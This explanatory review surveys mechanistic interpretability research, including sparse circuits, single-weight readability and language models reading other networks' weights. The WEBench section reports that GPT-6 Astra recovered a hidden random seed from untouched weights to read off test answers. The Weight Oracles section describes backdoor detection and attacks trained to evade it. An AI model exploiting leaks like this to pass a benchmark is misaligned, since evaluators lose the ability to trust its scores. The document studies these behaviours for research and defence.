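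Bushnaq and colleagues used an odd-one-out test to measure how readable the subcomponents are in general. They gave a language model several pieces of text on which a subcomponent was important, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The subcomponents scored about as well as features from transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The test shows that the texts on which a subcomponent matters have something in common, but it doesn't show what the subcomponent computes.

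### Training a model with most weights at zero

The alternative is to train a model to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many entries.

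They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that switches on or off individual neurons, attention channels and connections to the residual stream. The mask had to keep as few parts as possible while holding the loss on the task low. They fixed the deleted parts at their average activation over the training text instead of setting them to zero. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely harmed the model's performance on the task.

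The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. These components have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think that someone could have found this circuit without examples of the task.

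A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one open bracket among 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with the whole network intact. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for this explanation of the circuit than the circuit's low loss, because the researchers hadn't used the long lists to find the circuit.

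Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable if the total number of parameters stays fixed. Making the model wider without adding non-zero weights improves both circuit size and capability, but Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to ever match the most capable dense ones.

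The researchers therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to have matching computations, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type. A similar experiment on predicting a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

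### Small circuits can be misleading

A small circuit that does a task well may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, following a sentence's opening clause with "is" if the clause contained a male name and "when" if it contained a female one. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, even though there was no reason for the model to contain one. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", was easier, needing only about 10 nodes.

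Even on sensible tasks, the pruned circuits differed from the original model. One head that attended strongly to the name in the original model attended equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the signals it kept were strong only on names. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the original model and to female names in the circuit.

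The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the same answer as choosing the one that doesn't match the second. The original model can't have relied on the second name in this way, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on such sentences, so anyone who used those circuits to predict the model's answers there would have been wrong.

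Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Normalisation is part of the problem. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the last normalisation step magnifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Keeping the original scaling made the circuits larger, and it improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. The results therefore don't show how often Gao and colleagues' own circuits are unfaithful.

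Bushnaq and colleagues had the same problem with their decomposed model. After "The princess lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction, first with adversarial ablations and then with a simple mask.

| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with only these | Probability under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 150, chosen with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.443 |
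| 6, chosen with a simple mask | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents are easy to interpret. Four pass the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But the small circuit gives its prediction a higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out the pathways that favour other words. When the adversary switches some of these back on, the circuit no longer makes that prediction. The larger circuit is much more robust to the adversary, but the researchers traced only its strongest pathways and didn't try to explain all 150 parts.

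They conclude that many published circuits may have the same weakness, since most methods for finding them don't use an adversary. In *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they nevertheless describe parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This seems optimistic given the reconstruction figures above, at least for anyone who needs an explanation that accounts for most of a model's performance.

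### Can people read single weights?

A circuit explains what weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules, in the form of Python functions, to describe those places. To score a rule, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

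$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{loss with the weight only where the rule applies}-\text{original loss}}{\text{loss without the weight}-\text{original loss}}$$

If the loss is 2.3400 with the weight, 2.3404 without it, and 2.3401 with the weight restored only where the rule applies, the recovery is 75%. A rule passes if its recovery is at least 75% and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It also can't apply to more than half of all positions, since a rule that always applies would recover everything. The rule "the current token is 'import' or 'from'" passed for one weight in Gao and colleagues' model.

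Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested non-zero weights from the MLP layers of four models. The strictest test, in the last column, requires a rule to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

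The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31%, which doesn't match any of these columns. The models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the pass rates changed by up to 30 percentage points. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Of those two, the sparse model has over six times as high a share of non-zero weights that pass the strictest test.

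Even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights fail the strictest test. Some may have a role that the rules can't express, such as detecting that a piece of text refers to a person. The rules that pass are mostly lists of tokens, which show when a weight matters but not what it does. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and separate rules link them to numbers with one, two or three digits, among other things. Explaining what the neuron computes would also require knowing how these inputs combine and where its output goes.

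### Do connections in the weights appear on real prompts?

Another way to test a reading of the weights is to compare it with what happens on a particular prompt. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this with transcoder features in three language models. They calculated the virtual weights to each feature from earlier features and tokens, and kept only those much stronger than the rest. This gave them a list of tokens that should activate the feature.

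Their example of agreement is a feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The feature responds to the word "all", and its weights connect it strongly to one feature in layer 18 and another in layer 16. Both connections appeared again when the researchers traced the contributions to the feature on the prompt "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature also responds to "all", and its connection to a feature in the first layer appeared in both analyses too. This is encouraging, but it is one feature on one prompt, and the researchers don't guarantee that the connections matter every time the word appears.

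The same feature also shows how reading weights can fail. The tokens with the largest virtual weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but the feature doesn't activate on any of them. On the prompt, the largest contribution came from the embedding of "all". Similarly, a feature for insects that live on plants is strongly connected to one for lists of frequently asked questions. Such connections may be interference weights.

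Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore run each candidate token through the model on its own and keep it only if the feature activates. This check removes false connections but can also remove real ones. For example, the weights connect a layer-3 feature for Python code that draws graphs to an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". The connection is plausible, but these words don't activate the layer-3 feature on their own. It may also need the surrounding code, which we can't determine from the weights alone.

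After the check, they had descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The middle layers of the two newer models had the fewest descriptions. The researchers think this is probably because these models encode token positions in a way that adds more nonlinear steps. A language model judged the descriptions at least as clear as those that other methods produce from large samples of text, but the weight-based descriptions more often left out things that the features responded to.

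### Where the data comes in

All of these methods use more than the language model's weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues need no text to describe a feature, but they start with transcoders that other researchers trained on text.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, come closest to avoiding data. They approximate a trained weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This inserts a row of new units, each with few inputs and few outputs. Their standard version uses a small sample of activations to determine which errors matter. Another version uses only the weights, but it has to treat all input directions as equally common. In the two-by-two example above, it could not distinguish the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both versions still need examples of a task to identify which units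 the task uses.

Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters and, after some further training, all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. They report matching the accuracy of transcoders and Goodfire's method with less than 1% of the data. Goodfire's method in its original form did not reproduce the models accurately enough for them to compare circuits. This is only weak evidence against Goodfire's method, because they were testing a competing method and applied it to single matrices instead of the whole model it was designed for.

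The word "readable" also has a different meaning in each study:

| Study | What chooses the parts | What checks them | Measure of readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues | Text and the original model's outputs | Loss on other text, ablations | A language model can spot the odd one out |
| Gao and colleagues | Training on code, then loss on each task | Ablations, new inputs | Few connections in each circuit |
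| Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim | Text where removing a weight matters | Ablations on new text | A short rule says when a weight matters |
| Golimblevskaia and colleagues | Weights of transcoders trained on text | Running the model on single tokens | A language model's scores for descriptions |
| Yan and colleagues | Weights, usually with some activations | Ablations on each task | Few units and connections in each circuit |

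These measures can't rank the methods, because a circuit can have few connections, or weights with clear descriptions, without anyone understanding how it works. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour, but none of the studies did this. The nearest example is Gao and colleagues' prediction about long nested lists, which came from about a day's work on one circuit.

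## Can a language model read another network's weights?

In the studies above, language models helped by writing rules for single weights or describing features. In November 2026, researchers began giving a language model all the weights of another network and asking it what the network does. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, named this approach weight-space programming, a term that also covers editing a network's weights and writing them from scratch. In the strictest version, the language model receives the weights as text and has no calculator, no code and no way to run the network. A correct answer can come only from the weights, the wording of the question or the language model's prior knowledge.

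Success can mean predicting a property of the network, stating its algorithm or editing it correctly. If a network adds two numbers $n$ and $m$ modulo 97, a reader predicts a property by saying that it adds, and states the algorithm by describing the waves and phases it uses. An edit could make the network subtract, but this doesn't require knowing the algorithm. Swapping the input weights for each value of $m$ with those for $97-m$ makes the network compute $n-m$, even if it has memorised the whole addition table.

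### Eight experiments with GPT-6 Astra

Takehi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on eight kinds of task, with these main results:

| Task | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 | |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 | |
| Name the language a small text model learned, without seeing its input and output layers | 6 of 6 | Guessing: 1 in 3 |
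| Pick the more flattering of two language models | 0 of 4 from weights; 3 of 3 with attention patterns | Guessing: 1 in 2 |
| Repair a car controller | Succeeds in 1,024 of 1,024 episodes | 0 of 256 before |
| Write networks for Breakout, Asterix and Seaquest | Scores of 517.4, 53.2 and 53.1 | Trained networks: 25.3, 55.2 and 88.9 |
| Write a Go network with 1.5 million weights | Wins 26–43% of games, or 70–79% if allowed 50 test runs | Against a trained network of the same size |
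| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 48.1% on the MATH-500 test | 7.9% before |

Some of these results rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four answers, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*. The model's access to tools also varied. It named the games and repaired the car controller in single replies without tools. That controller had 171,664 weights, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). For the Go network and Qwen, the model could run Python code and, in the best results, run the network 50 times.

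The game test is the clearest case of reading weights as text. Each network had 17,253 weights and received the game as a 10 × 10 grid with five channels, which the prompt labelled with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". The first layer had 32 neurons, so 10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 of the weights connected a labelled grid cell to a neuron. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of Python can turn these weights into a recognisable picture by measuring how strongly the neurons respond to each cell in each channel. In the Breakout network, the strong "agent" weights lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves. Goedecke thinks most people could identify at least three of the four games from such pictures.

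GPT-6 Astra did something similar without running code, but it had the same advantage as someone reading a two-layer network, because each input weight had a known meaning. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also describes the ability as reading input layers. The ability does not require the strongest models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, used the same prompts with a much smaller model, which correctly named Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man after 46 to 65 minutes each.

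The text models were harder because the researchers had removed the layers whose weights connect to known characters. GPT-6 Astra named the right language each time, but with a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. It also listed the attention heads that copy earlier characters, and its list exactly matched the researchers' measurements in all three models. This is the closest the study came to testing whether the model can state a trained network's algorithm, though copying heads are only one part of that algorithm. Maier notes that Elhage and colleagues had already published the method.

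Writing a game-playing network is a different skill from reading a trained one. For Breakout, the model designed a simple program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated it into weights. Maier would have liked a baseline that ran the same program as ordinary code.

The Qwen edit changed only 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. GPT-6 Astra found that Qwen often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. It traced the problem to a direction that the MLPs in two layers wrote to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, so the edit mainly let Qwen finish answers it could already give. Takehi and colleagues also tried Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. With 25 permitted runs instead of 50, Qwen reached only 14.1%. They made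 only one attempt for each number of runs, so it's unclear how reliably the method would work again.

### Reading or recalling?

A language model could name Breakout by working out what the weights do, or by matching a few clues to a famous game. Takehi and colleagues' prompts for the four games differed only in the weights, so these must have caused the differences between the answers. Removing the outer layers of the text models took away the most obvious clues. But neither step shows how much of an answer the model filled in from memory.

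Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this more directly with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude received every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters as text, with no tools and no class names. It correctly identified the training set of two of the classifiers as CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal.

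Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs, moving the vehicles from their usual positions at 0, 1, 8 and 9 to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the two groups from the output weights, but it named the outputs from memory, using the usual CIFAR-10 order. It took the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. When Ahmed shuffled the values within each weight matrix, which destroyed the grouping, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

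Claude made similar mistakes with networks trained on less famous data. It identified the dataset as CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It also said that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy recognised animals, and it labelled the classifier's output for trees "frog".

However, Claude got some calculations right. Each network stored a running variance that started at 1, and each training update kept 90% of the old value and added 10% of a new measurement. Claude saw values near 0.729, which is 0.9³, and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three updates, which nobody could learn from the network's answers alone.

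Ahmed tested only one model, mostly with a single run per condition. No reader could easily follow 125,000 weights without a calculator, but the practical limit probably depends on the question. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* reports that Liu and Yang found GPT-6 Astra reliable on networks with 353 weights and less reliable on those with 3,457. It could still name a game from a network with 17,253 weights.

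### WEBench

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks that involve reading, repairing, merging or otherwise working with small networks. The language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself, because it can write Python programs to analyse the weights. It can also run a network up to 50 times, but it can't train a network or fit an answer to a network's outputs.

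Each test case has to meet four conditions:

- The researchers have an answer that passes.
- The files don't leak the answer, and guessing succeeds less than 1% of the time.
- A fixed set of simple methods fails.
- A written argument explains how permitted methods could find an answer.

The researchers count a miss as a failure only if they have found a permitted method that passes that case. The rule against leaks was necessary because, in early versions of some tasks, GPT-6 Astra worked out the random seed behind a network's initial weights from weights that training hadn't changed. It could then regenerate the initial weights and read off the hidden answer. After the researchers fixed one such task, GPT-6 Astra's passes on it fell from four out of five to none.

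GPT-6 Astra passed 1,218 of the 1,461 scored cases, or 83%. The score excludes another 149 cases that the model failed and for which the researchers have no permitted solution. Including them would lower the pass rate to 76%.

| What determines the right answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 |
| The weights and stated statistical assumptions | 256 of 271 |
| Behaviour on real data that the model doesn't receive | 514 of 742 |

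GPT-6 Astra passed every case in which a program had written the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. Its perfect score in the first row therefore doesn't mean that it can read every trained network. Even the trained networks in the test had at most about 400,000 parameters.

Some successes on trained networks relied on statistics stored alongside the weights. Suppose three neurons take red and green values as inputs, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the file records variances of 4, 1 and 7 for their weighted sums. The third variance equals the first two plus twice the covariance of red and green, so the covariance must be (7 − 4 − 1)/2 = 1. GPT-6 Astra used 96 such equations to work out how colours vary together in photographs it had never seen. It then used the result to adapt a classifier to photographs with missing colour values, and passed 49 of 50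 cases.

### A success: reading a counter

One task asks how many steps pass before each output of a recurrent network repeats. The network contains counters, each made from two ReLU units. A counter with period 3 has these weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}r\\p\end{pmatrix}_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\1&-3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}r\\p\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

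Starting from $r=1$ and $p=0$, it runs as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $p$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At step 1, $r$ is 2 and $p$ is 1. Before ReLU, the next values are 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, so both units become zero and the count starts again. The unit $p$ therefore pulses every third step. For a period of $P$, the weight −3 becomes $-P$ and the second bias becomes $3-P$, so a reader can find the period from these parameters without running the network.

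Other units respond when two counters pulse together. Suppose the first pulses at steps that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, and the second at steps that leave remainder 3 when divided by 6. They pulse together at step 9 and every 12 steps after that. If the second counter pulsed at remainder 2 instead, they would never pulse together, because the first would pulse only on odd steps and the second only on even steps. Running the network could show only that they hadn't pulsed together yet.

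GPT-6 Astra rescaled the units to turn the weights into whole numbers, identified the counters and applied the Chinese remainder theorem. In one network, counters with periods of 152 and 428 coincided every 16,264 steps and drove a chain of four more counters. The last output repeated after 26,966,815,349,760 steps, but runs were limited to 1,024 steps. The model passed all 20 cases without running any of the networks. Passing required working out each network's algorithm as well as predicting a number.

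### A failure: combining two classes

Another task starts with a classifier for 20 breeds of cat and dog. GPT-6 Astra had no photographs and had to rewrite the final layer so that each of ten new classes combined two similar-looking breeds.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani use two features, dark ears and stripes, to explain what went wrong. The weights are (6, 0) for one breed and (0, 6) for the other. A photograph with dark ears and no stripes has features (1, 0), so it scores 6 for the first breed and 0 for the second. Suppose a rival class scores 4.

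| Weights for the combined class | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two breeds: (3, 3) | 3 | Rival class |
| Larger weight for each feature: (6, 6) | 6 | Combined class |

GPT-6 Astra used averages, or blends close to them, for all ten networks. It didn't test any of its answers, and all ten failed. Taking the larger weights passes on eight of the ten. This rule always gives at least the higher of the two original scores, because the features are never negative. It can overshoot, since a photograph with both features would score 12. When the researchers stated in the task that the features are never negative, GPT-6 Astra found this rule itself and passed eight cases.

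### Other mistakes on trained networks

In some failures, GPT-6 Astra treated a nonlinear network as linear. Removing a neuron's ReLU has no effect if the neuron's weights and inputs are never negative, but otherwise it can change the neuron's output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra proved from the signs of the weights that removing ReLU wouldn't change the output, and it passed all 70 cases. In another, it assumed without checking that certain neurons never received negative inputs. In one failed case, all 83 of the neurons it had simplified did receive negative inputs on real photographs. Putting ReLU back turned a 13.3-point loss of accuracy on one group of breeds into a 1-point gain.

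It also mistook similar weights for similar behaviour. When asked which breed each output of a shuffled classifier recognised, it grouped outputs with similar weights and used faint colour clues to tell similar breeds apart, without ever running the classifier. Mixing up two similar-looking breeds was enough to fail a case. It passed seven of ten cases when given seven of the 12 names, but only one when given none.

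GPT-6 Astra predicted the direction of an edit's effect more reliably than its size. It correctly said whether edits would raise or lower recognition of a breed in all 30 scored cases. It passed only 2 of the 27 scored cases in which it had to say whether repairs would bring accuracy within eight points of a healthy network's. The two tasks used different networks, so this is not a controlled comparison.

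When the answer depended on unseen data, GPT-6 Astra failed 41% of the cases in which it never ran a network and 20% of those in which it ran one at least once. Differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap. On 30 cases chosen from the tasks where GPT-6 Astra did worst, it had passed 13, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra passed 29. Choosing cases this way exaggerates the improvement, but the newer model's result shows that a language model can solve nearly all of these cases.

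### Training a model to read weights

The models above had no special training in reading weights. In *Weight Oracles* (October 2026), Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained Qwen 2.5 3B to do it. Their target networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. They gave Qwen the weights as vectors rather than text. A learned matrix turned each row of weights into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the size Qwen uses for a token, and a label vector identified the matrix the row came from.

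Kabra and colleagues first trained Qwen to predict a network's outputs. It learned to multiply a weight matrix by a vector after a long plateau and a sudden jump, much like grokking. But when it had to compute the whole MLP step, it stayed at 45% accuracy. A predictor that ignored the MLP's weights would do equally well, because the residual connection carries much of the answer past the MLP. They then split the calculation so that Qwen did five weight multiplications and ordinary code did the other steps. This combination reached 99% accuracy on networks that Qwen hadn't seen in training.

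A separate version was trained to answer 17 fixed questions, such as "Does this model have dead neurons in its MLP?" The networks it was trained on had harmless oddities, such as enlarged attention weights or neurons set to zero. None had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Kabra and colleagues then combined the answers to 13 of the questions into a suspicion score and tested whether it could detect backdoors. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random network with a backdoor gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the standard attack, Weight Oracles reached 0.93. The table shows a separate test with four kinds of attack:

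| Attack | Overall size of the weights | Statistics of the attention weights | Weight Oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to evade the statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weakened to avoid detection | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-made attention detector did better on the standard attack, but it was little better than guessing, or worse, on the last two. Weight Oracles were more consistent across attacks, but they would still raise many false alarms in practice. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, they also flagged 20% of clean networks. If 10 of 1,000 networks had backdoors, we would expect about 9 correct warnings and 198 false ones.

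The oracle predicts that a network is suspicious, but it doesn't identify the trigger or explain how the backdoor works. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate networks lowered the AUROC across the four attacks from 0.81 to 0.73. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller detector that isn't a language model could do as well with the same training.

### Which answers need a run to check?

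For some of these tasks, the researchers already knew the answer or could calculate it. For others, they had to run a network.

| Study | Task | Achievement | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | Name the game | Property | Known from training |
| Takehi and colleagues | Find copying heads | Part of an algorithm | Measurements of the heads |
| Takehi and colleagues | Repair the car controller | Edit | Running the network |
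| Ahmed | Name the classes | Property | Known from training |
| Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani | Find when outputs repeat | Property, found through the algorithm | Exact calculation |
| Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani | Combine two breeds | Edit | Running the network on photographs |
| Kabra and colleagues | Detect a backdoor | Property | The researchers had planted it |

If a proof shows that the original and edited networks give the same output for every possible input, as one did for the neurons with no negative weights, we don't need to run them to check the edit.

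Few of these tasks directly test whether a language model can state an algorithm. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to test this. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote transformers for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, by setting their weights in code, without training. It then described each transformer in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the transformer from the description.

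All the rebuilt transformers were 100% accurate on new examples, but this alone is weak evidence, because a capable model could solve these tasks in its own way. Mehta and colleagues therefore also compared the transformers' sizes. Those rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many. So the descriptions conveyed something about the particular designs. This test would be harder to pass with a trained network, which may not use any algorithm that fits in 200 words.
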